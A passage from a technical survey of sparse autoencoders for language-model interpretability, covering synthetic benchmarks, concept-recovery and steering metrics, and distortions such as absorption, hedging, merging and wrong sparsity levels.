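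Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's much better performance to its hard limit on the number of active latents for every sample, which leaves training fewer alternative ways to reduce the error. BatchTopK, by contrast, can use extra latents on difficult samples. However, TopK had no comparable advantage on real activations when they tested it against SAEs with frozen random weights, and they concluded that its success was an artifact of the simplified setup.

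The failures may also be partly an artifact of crowding 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real features would only make the task harder because they are correlated. Correlation probably does make it harder, but real features may also be less crowded. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, a typical absent feature picks up interference of $\sqrt{20/100}$, about 0.45 times the strength of a present one. The worst of the 3,200 picks up about 1.5 times that strength, enough to be mistaken for a present feature. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the typical interference would be 0.26 times the strength of a present feature.

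### Adding correlation and hierarchy

The dataset in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is less crowded and more structured. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once, which puts typical interference at 0.21. Two-thirds of the features are arranged in trees. A child can appear only when its parent does, and siblings can't appear together. For example, "dog" and "bird" each imply "animal" but exclude each other. Features also have weak random correlations with features outside their trees. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a real SAE presumably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

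The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the true feature that its decoder vector matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The score combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The best design, Matryoshka, peaked at an $F_1$ of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same activations with labels averaged 0.974. Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) raised recall but lowered precision, so no value of L0 closed the gap. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a latent counts as firing at any value above zero, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a separate threshold for each probe to maximise its $F_1$.

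Stronger correlations between features generally raised explained variance while slightly lowering $F_1$. This fits earlier findings that an SAE can reconstruct better by mixing features that tend to occur together. The conflict between reconstruction and recovery was clearest in matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time instead of all at once. They had the best reconstruction of any design but poor recovery. When the researchers put the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, matching pursuit reconstructed even better and recovered even less. As in the random-dictionary calculation, an encoder that searches better can gain more from accidental overlaps. This may also help explain why the stronger encoders that Nelson and colleagues tried on Pythia-160M improved reconstruction without making training runs agree.

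Matryoshka SAEs came first in one of the two studies and last in the other on the same benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues reused the hyperparameters from their own experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned theirs for the benchmark and gave Matryoshka SAEs an extra loss term to revive dead latents. The studies also measured recovery differently. The exact cause of the disagreement is unclear, but an architecture's low recovery score may reflect the particular way it was trained rather than the architecture itself.

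It is hard to say how much of this applies to language models. SynthSAEBench does reproduce several patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of latent quality despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally, and probes outperform them all. Neighbouring features also overlap about as much as a billion random features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy are guesses, since nobody knows the true values for any language model. Every synthetic feature is also a single direction, which real features may not be.

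They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, reasoning that an architecture that fails when its assumptions hold by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is sound as long as the synthetic data are no harder than real data in some other respect, but the data in the 100-dimensional experiment probably are harder. Success on synthetic data is an even less reliable guide to success on a real model, and TopK's did not carry over.

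Synthetic data can also test the scores that researchers use on real models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether standard scores were higher for SAEs that recovered the known features better. To compute one of these scores, spurious correlation removal, researchers train a deliberately biased classifier, delete the latents most associated with the bias and measure how much of the bias disappears. This score was negatively correlated with recovery of the known features when many latents were deleted. Automated interpretability scores cannot be checked this way, because synthetic features come with no text to describe.

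### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested SAEs on real activations. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, trained SAEs on the activations, and compared them with public SAEs trained on ordinary text. Linear probes could detect each concept separately, so an SAE could in principle separate them too.

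The first measure is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). Let $c_j$ be 1 when a sentence has concept value $j$, such as "science", and 0 otherwise. For each value, one finds the latent $i(j)$ whose activity correlates most strongly with it on the training sentences, then measures the correlation $\rho$ on the test sentences and averages:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho\big(z_{i(j)},\, c_j\big).$$

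When a concept has several values, their scores are averaged first so each concept counts equally. The score is 1 only if every concept value has a single latent that tracks it exactly. *SynthSAEBench* uses the same name for a different quantity, the average cosine similarity between decoder vectors and the true directions they match.

Probes scored far higher than any autoencoder. The public SAEs did about as well as the best ordinary SAEs trained on the controlled sentences, so training on narrower data with fewer varying concepts helped little.

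A low MCC could mean that the SAE lost the concept, mixed it with others or spread it over many latents. Mueller and colleagues used four more scores to distinguish these cases. The scores are based on a table of importances, in which each entry $M_{ij}$ records how much a classifier for concept $j$ relies on latent $i$.

- *Disentanglement* asks whether a latent matters for only one concept. With $P_{ij} = M_{ij} / \sum_k M_{ik}$ and $K$ concepts, latent $i$ scores $D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$. This is 1 if the latent matters for one concept, ½ if it matters equally for two out of four, and 0 if it matters equally for all.
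- *Completeness* applies the same formula to the latents that matter for one concept, and is 1 if a single latent does all the work.
- *Informativeness* is the accuracy of a classifier that can use every latent.
- *Explicitness* is high if a very simple classifier already does as well as a complex one.

Every SAE design scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. This fits the pattern described in the first section, where latents are mostly monosemantic but a classifier needs about ten per concept before adding more stops helping much. A concept spread evenly over ten latents in a dictionary of 10,000 would still have a completeness of $1 - \log 10 / \log 10{,}000 = 0.75$, so the low scores suggest that many more than ten latents carry at least a little of each concept.

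The disentanglement score only detects mixing among the four labelled concepts, so a latent that fired on both science and something the grammar never varied would still count as disentangled. The ReLU SAEs were also hardly sparse, with about half of their latents active at a time on Gemma-2-2B, and their results were still improving at 50 latents per concept. The TopK SAEs had under 1% of latents active on that model, so they are better evidence about SAEs as people use them. They also needed about ten latents per concept.

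### What happens when one latent changes

If most latents track one concept, changing a latent should change only that concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering. For each concept value, they picked the latent that contributed most to a probe on the model's final layer, measuring contribution as the latent's activity times the gradient of the probe's output. They used contribution rather than correlation because earlier work had found that the latents that detect a concept in the input often don't control it in the output. They then set the chosen latent to five times its maximum value and measured the change in the final-layer probes' outputs.

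Write $\Delta_{i \to j}$ for the change in the log-probability of value $j$ when one steers with the latent for value $i$. The two measures are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i \to i}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{i \to j}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i \to i}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{j \to i}|}.$$

Selectivity compares a latent's intended effect with the sum of its side effects. Independence compares the effect of a concept's own latent on that concept with the sum of the effects of other concepts' latents on it. Both sums leave out other values of the same concept, since making a text more scientific should make it less like news.

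For ReLU and TopK SAEs, mean selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.32 and mean independence between 0.21 and 0.36. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Each sum covers seven to nine of the grammar's eleven concept values, so an average unrelated value moves about half as far as the target. A latent that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The ratio somewhat overstates side effects, because the two tenses compete and a single push on tense therefore counts twice. But even the most selective latent in these SAEs scored only 1.21, so its combined side effects were 83% of the intended effect.

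Shift autoencoders mostly did no better. In one setting, their mean selectivity reached 0.62 on Pythia-70M but was 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B. Mean independence was lower on Gemma-2-2B than on the much smaller Pythia-70M for every design reported, so there is little reason to expect side effects to fade as models grow.

Steering at five times the maximum is strong and may cause larger side effects than usual. The measurements also come from probes, whose readings can shift without a visible change in the text. Sometimes the text does clearly change. Given "Once upon a time," and a strengthened science latent, Gemma-2-2B began a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. Without steering, it wrote a reminiscence about a box of pencils.

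In a seemingly more encouraging result, Mueller and colleagues found that the effect of steering with two latents together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. They call such latents *disjoint* and conclude that the latents act on non-overlapping parts of the activation, but stress that this does not make them selective.

Two latents' effects can add up perfectly even when each latent also affects the other's concept. Suppose, as an invented example, that a science latent raises science by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, while a positive-sentiment latent raises positive sentiment by 2 and science by 1. Together they raise both by 3, the sum of their separate effects, though each latent's side effect is half as large as its main effect.

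The test may not even establish that the latents act on separate parts of the activation. If the later layers' response to the change were perfectly linear, the effects of any two directions would add up, including two copies of the same direction. Near-additivity does show that the combined effect is predictable, which could be useful. In the example, steering with the science latent at full strength and the positive latent at minus one half raises science by 1.5 and leaves sentiment unchanged. But working out that correction requires measuring the side effects with labelled examples, and the appeal of an SAE is that it needs no labels.

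### A task with a known mechanism

Tense and sentiment are concepts that people chose, and a model might not use them in the form people expect. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) partly avoids this problem by using a task whose mechanism Wang and colleagues had worked out in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the language model GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". It uses 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some detect which name occurs twice and where, some steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

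This account suggests describing each prompt by three attributes: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the name to predict is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximated by

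$$\hat{x} = \mathbb{E}[x] + u_{\text{name}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}.$$

An equally natural description by first, second and third name approximated the model's behaviour poorly. This is some evidence that the three attributes chosen match what the model uses.

The study compared a supervised dictionary with SAEs trained on prompts from the task and SAEs trained on general web text. The first test replaced the activations of groups of attention heads with their reconstructions and checked whether the model still preferred "Mary" to "John". The second removed the reconstructions, leaving only the average activation and the reconstruction error, and checked whether the model lost this preference. The supervised dictionary and the ReLU SAEs trained on task prompts did well on both tests, but the SAEs trained on web text did not.

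The harder test was to change one attribute. To turn "Mary" into another name, Makelov and colleagues removed one latent from the activation and added another, then checked whether the model predicted the same token as it did with a real activation from a prompt containing the new name. A dictionary with a latent for every full combination of names and order would pass this test without separating the attributes, because swapping one latent would replace the whole activation. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

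ReLU SAEs trained on the task were markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated and especially TopK SAEs came close to it, particularly when an algorithm could pick whichever latents brought the activation nearest to the target. They did less well when restricted to latents whose activity matched the relevant name. The 2024 version of *Towards Principled Evaluations* had concluded that SAEs controlled the model less well than supervised features, but the newer architectures changed that conclusion. An SAE with frozen random decoder vectors did much worse than a trained one, which indicates that the learned directions mattered for this task.

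However, the TopK SAEs used three active latents per activation, the same as the number of attributes in the answer key. This gave them an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary use, where nobody knows that number.

Even on the task's own prompts, the SAEs missed information that the model was using. One attention head represents both the name to predict and the repeated name, and removing either changes the model's preference by a similar amount. Across a wide range of settings, Makelov and colleagues found reasonably accurate latents for up to 85% of the names to predict but for no more than 10% of the repeated names. The vectors for the names to predict were slightly longer, and when they shrank these vectors, latents for the repeated names began to appear. The SAEs often used ten or more latents to represent the order of the names, which has only two values, and most of these latents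 were active on small groups of prompts with nothing obvious in common.

In one of two smaller experiments on other tasks, GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. Exchanging two latents of an SAE trained on the task gave the same prediction as the real activation 90% of the time, compared with 38% without the edit.

The other experiment is closer to normal SAE use, because the researchers trained TopK SAEs on the same general data as the model, a 33-million-parameter network that writes children's stories. Each prompt described a child who loved an animal and a sport, such as cats and football, and ended by saying that the child "really loved both". The researchers tried to swap the animal or the sport in the model's activations. With the supervised dictionary, the new animal ranked first among the six possible animals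 on 73% of prompts, close to the 77% they got by inserting a real activation. Changing up to eight SAE latents did not reproduce the full effect. In these experiments, SAEs came close to supervised features mainly when trained on prompts from the task itself, which requires knowing in advance what to look for.

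## How can the sparsity objective split, merge or hide concepts?

SAEs are trained to reconstruct their input accurately with few active latents, and a dictionary with one latent per concept is often not the best way to do both. A latent can lower the loss by staying inactive on some instances of its concept, or by representing several concepts at once. More training data does not correct these distortions, because they lower the loss.

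### Absorption

Suppose that 10% of tokens are punctuation marks and 2% are commas. Suppose also that the model represents punctuation by a direction $p$ and commas by a direction $c$, which are perpendicular unit vectors. If we ignore everything else the model represents, the activation is $p + c$ at a comma and $p$ at any other punctuation mark.

An SAE with one latent per concept has a punctuation latent with decoder vector $p$ and a comma latent with decoder vector $c$, and both fire at a comma. Alternatively, the comma latent can have the decoder vector $(p + c)/\sqrt2$, which reconstructs a comma's activation by itself, while the punctuation latent stays off at commas.

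| Tokens | Share | One latent per concept | Absorbing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other punctuation | 8% | punctuation 1 | punctuation 1 |
| Commas | 2% | punctuation 1, comma 1 | comma 1.41 |
| Average L0 | | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Average L1 | | 0.12 | 0.108 |

Both codes reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the absorbing code is sparser by either measure. Its punctuation latent misses a fifth of all punctuation marks. A one-layer encoder can compute this code by setting the punctuation latent to $(p - c)\cdot x$, which is 1 at a full stop and 0 at a comma. A TopK SAE has no penalty to reduce, but absorption still frees one of its $k$ places for another latent.

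In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect absorption and produced it in a small SAE with four latents and four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent, but still recovered the other two features perfectly.

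The comma example assumes that both directions always have the same strength. If their ratio varies from comma to comma, one latent cannot reproduce both parts exactly. Absorption then lowers the loss only where the gain in sparsity outweighs the added error. In real activations, the general latent may therefore fire weakly on some instances instead of switching off.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using a spelling task, because its answers are easy to check. They gave the model examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They compared linear probes for each letter with the best-matching latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs, and no SAE did as well as the probes.

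In one SAE at layer 3, a latent detected an initial S with an $F_1$ of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the activation. Switching this latent off reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other. After the researchers removed the S direction from its decoder vector, switching it off had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that appeared to detect only that word.

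The *absorption rate* measures how often this happens. It counts the tokens that a probe classifies correctly but where none of the main latents for the letter activate and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has the dominant effect on the model's answer. Chanin and colleagues divide this count by the number of letters the probe gets right. They set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent activates weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

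Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones and others trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher for wider and sparser SAEs. Reading the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, the usual way of inspecting it, will not reveal absorption, because the latent doesn't fire at all on the missing cases.

### Splitting in larger dictionaries

In *feature splitting*, several specific latents replace a general one. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with uppercase "L". They train a classifier on one latent, then two, then three, and count a split whenever an extra latent raises $F_1$ by more than 0.03. This kind of splitting does little harm, because the parts are easy to find and combine.

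Splitting is more serious when no general latent remains. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a punctuation latent that is replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The model may still use the general category, but its direction now remains only as a component of each specific latent's decoder vector. Absorption can be a partial version of the same process. In SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

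Larger dictionaries also learn concepts that smaller ones lack. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separated the two effects with *stitching*, which adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller SAE and should replace the corresponding latents there instead of being added to them.

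Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues mostly sorted latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. For SAEs on GPT-2 Small, they counted a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. When they doubled a dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger one's latents were new. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 on inputs where this latent fired, and by 0.48 on the rest.

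Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Stitching cannot rule out a complete dictionary, since an even larger SAE might contain every feature, but larger dictionaries can also merge concepts more easily.

### Merging, and latents made of other latents

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A sparse autoencoder can describe any coloured shape with six separate latents, two of them active at a time, or with nine combined latents, only one of them active at a time. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and have strength 1, using combined latents reduces L0 from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, with no loss of accuracy. This is true even if colour and shape are completely independent. Dictionary size limits merging, because two attributes with $n$ values each need $2n$ separate latents but $n^2$ combined ones. Concepts that often occur together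 are the best candidates for merging, since a combined latent saves an active latent on many tokens.

Leask and colleagues found latents in larger SAEs whose decoder vectors resembled those of several latents in a smaller SAE, as would be expected if the larger SAEs had merged concepts. To decompose such latents, they trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. It reconstructed 49,152 decoder vectors from a GPT-2 Small SAE using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four meta-latents active per vector. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

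A latent's meta-latents usually give enough information to identify it. Given only their descriptions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on the model's activations. Replacing their decoder vectors with the closest ones from such an SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

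Leask and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are not atomic. Their evidence supports this well for decoder vectors, but the model could still have a separate feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and some of the rest may come from a direction specific to Einstein. The comma example also shows that absorption can add the direction of a more general concept to the latent for a real, distinct one.

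*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) challenges the broader hope that SAEs would find a *canonical* set of features, one that is unique, complete and atomic. Uniqueness is also doubtful because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that training runs share only some of their latents. The first paper advises trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

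### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary leaves less room for absorption and merging, but it creates a different problem. Take the punctuation example again and allow only one latent. The sensible choice seems to be a pure punctuation latent, which leaves an error of 1 at each comma, or 0.02 averaged over all tokens. Now tilt the latent's direction by an angle $\theta$ from $p$ towards $c$, using the same direction for the encoder and decoder. The average error becomes

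$$0.12 - 0.08\cos^2\theta - 0.02(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2,$$

which is smallest at about 13 degrees, where it is 0.015. The best single latent is therefore a punctuation latent with some comma mixed in, and the comma part is 0.24 times as large as the punctuation part.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this *hedging*. They trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data in which, as here, the specific feature accompanied the general one 20% of the time. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one. When two features occurred together less often than chance, the latent included a negative amount of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help in either case, because the mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the features were independent, the latent contained only one of them, though the SAE's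 learned offset included some of the other.

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder vectors should lose their components along the directions that the new latents now cover. The *hedging degree* is the average movement of the old decoder vectors within the space spanned by the new ones, minus their movement within the space spanned by 64 random vectors.

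On Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. One added latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder vector lost the most of this new direction responded to the HTML attribute that links to style sheets. This fits the hedging account, although an old latent's decoder vector could also move because the new latent has taken over some of the inputs it used to respond to.

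Enlarging the dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. A real SAE probably shows both problems, since it lacks latents for some concepts and has several for others.

### Nested and orthogonal dictionaries as repairs

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. Suppose the punctuation latent is in the inner dictionary and the comma latent is outside it. If the punctuation latent switches off at commas, the inner dictionary's squared error there rises from 1 to 2, which adds 0.02 to the average loss. This cost opposes the gain from absorption. The full loss adds up the errors of all the nested dictionaries,

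$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\, \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes, and every weight $\beta_m$ is 1 in the standard version.

In an artificial hierarchy of features, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE absorbed the general features, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered nearly all of them cleanly. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and less similar decoder vectors, which suggests less merging. They were also better at detecting and erasing concepts. These results often held up or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs got worse. However, Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction and took somewhat longer to train. According to *HiPACE* (2026), Matryoshka designs also rank highest at moderate L0 on *SAEBench*,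 a widely used set of SAE tests.

However, the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues noticed that the two distortions affect a general latent's encoder in opposite ways, since absorption subtracts the specific concept and hedging adds it. Lowering the weight of the inner dictionaries can make the two roughly cancel. In an example with one general and three specific features, an inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested sizes from 128 to 32,768 and gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This SAE beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests while keeping absorption low. Heavier inner weights did better on spurious correlation removal, but Chanin later found that this score could move in the opposite direction to the recovery of known features. A single set of weights can't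 balance every group of concepts, because the best weight depends on how often the concepts occur together.

Another approach penalises overlap between decoder vectors. In the comma example, absorption raises the cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors from 0 to 0.71, so a penalty on squared similarity would add 0.5 times its weight to the loss. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains TopK SAEs with such a penalty. But absorption does not always raise the similarity this much. The "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12 to the direction for S, or 0.014 when squared, and was effective because it fired so strongly. The penalty can also do damage by pushing the latents for related concepts apart when the model itself uses overlapping directions for them.

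*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder and another's decoder among the general latents at the top of a hierarchy. The penalty's clearest benefit was a large reduction in dead latents. A penalty of this form would not detect absorption in the comma example, because the absorbing encoder direction $p - c$ is at right angles to the absorbing decoder vector $(p + c)/\sqrt2$. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead proposes matching pursuit SAEs for hierarchical concepts. These SAEs allow related decoder vectors to overlap, but they recovered features poorly on SynthSAEBench.

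*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text, which consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term that encourages an SAE to use the same latents for the same concept in different samples. It reduced both splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction.

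### Too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 mixes features even when its dictionary is large enough. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and compare SAE designs by how well they reconstruct at each level of sparsity. The paper's simplest case has five orthogonal features, each present 40% of the time, so two are active on average. One feature is positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. At an L0 of 1.8, even an SAE that started from the correct dictionary moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the first feature, or a negative component when the correlations were negative.

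This happens for the same reason as hedging, except that the SAE has too few active latents instead of too few dictionary entries. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso restricted L0 to 5. The correct dictionary then had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE with mixed latents reached 2.73. Anyone comparing the two by reconstruction at fixed sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

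Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 corrupted all of them. SAEs that started training with too many active latents and gradually reduced them to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started with too few never fully recovered.

To find the right value without knowing the features, they suggest the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder vectors,

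$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|,$$

since latents that share unwanted components point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, which was also where classifiers built on a few latents worked best. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. On Gemma-2-2B the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above that point, so the measure is better at ruling out low values than at identifying the best one.

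The right L0 may also differ by concept. Chanin and colleagues found that single latents tracked first letters most cleanly at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200. As on SynthSAEBench, higher values raised recall but lowered precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise suspect that at an L0 of 750, some latents fire too often while others still fire too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, performed better than BatchTopK at high L0, and in the artificial data their L0 settled near the true value across a wide range of penalties.

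*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) instead lets the number of active latents (L0) vary with the input, adding latents until their combined size matches that of the activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that this tends to produce a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical.

Setting an SAE's L0 to its true value does not remove absorption. In the comma example the true L0 is 0.12. An SAE with that L0 could still absorb the punctuation feature into the comma latent, which would lower L0 by 0.02, and then use the 0.02 to activate other latents.

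### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

All these distortions can occur when each concept has a single direction, but some concepts have more structure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations for days, colours, temperatures and ages, and found smooth curves and surfaces. They call these shapes *manifolds*, though they acknowledge that real activations may not meet the mathematical definition. The shapes affect the model's behaviour. Moving an activation gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average changed the model's predictions smoothly.

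An SAE tends to break a curved shape such as a circle into pieces. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin of a plane. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reproduce every point exactly, but two of them must be active almost everywhere. Twelve evenly spaced latents can each cover an arc of 30 degrees with only one active at a time, and the average squared error is 2.3%. If the dictionary has room for twelve, training usually favors them, because halving the number of active latents (L0) outweighs the small error. Each latent then looks like a detector for one narrow range of the concept, and none represents the whole circle.

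Bhalla and colleagues distinguish *capture*, where a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape, from *shattering*, where different latents cover separate patches. *Dilution* lies between these: many overlapping latents fire together, and no small group spans the shape. In SAEs trained on artificial shapes, capture was best with about four active latents. Fewer led to shattering and more to dilution.

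They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those with an explained variance above 0.85. For each shape, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which indicates dilution. When the shape represented calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone looking at one of these latents alone might not guess that it belongs to a timeline.

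One way to find the groups afterwards is to study which latents fire together. Bhalla and colleagues record each latent as $s_i = 1$ when it is on and $-1$ when it is off, and fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \text{constant}.$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents, which is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other, as latents for neighbouring patches do. Grouping latents with strong links of either sign recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Similarity between decoder vectors did not reveal these groups. The researchers describe the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts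 blur the links.

A more direct repair is to let the basic unit have several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary into blocks of directions and keeps the few blocks with the largest total strength on each input. Sparsity limits how many blocks are active but not how the activation varies within a block. On artificial data made by adding shapes together, single blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance of the shape they matched, against about 53% for a TopK SAE, though these data fit the block model by design. In the image model InceptionV1, one block represented curves of every orientation, whereas individual neurons and SAE latents each covered a narrow range of orientations.

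Blocks are harder to interpret because rotating the directions inside a block leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so its individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. Users need further analysis to see how the concept varies. The tests so far are on image models. On one of these, DINOv3, blocks used only two to four dimensions on average even when they had 16 available, but language concepts may differ.

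Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain many of the disappointing results with SAEs, including disagreement between training runs and unreliable steering. Curvature may well contribute, but absorption, hedging and the effects of a wrong L0 all appear in artificial data where every concept is a single straight direction.

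## Are the learned features interpretable, and does the evidence survive random controls?

A latent can absorb, hedge or merge concepts and still be easy to describe, so these distortions don't settle whether people can understand what an SAE learns. Early studies concluded that they can, mostly by comparing latents with neurons. Since 2025, researchers have added tougher comparisons, with untrained language models and with SAEs whose weights stay partly random. If these random systems score as well, the score is weak evidence about what a model has learned.

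### Human ratings and famous latents

Bricken and colleagues gave a rater a mixture of latents and neurons from their one-layer model without revealing which were which. The rater tried to interpret each one and graded the interpretation on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. Besides the Arabic-script latent, the team studied in detail latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64, a way of writing data as text.

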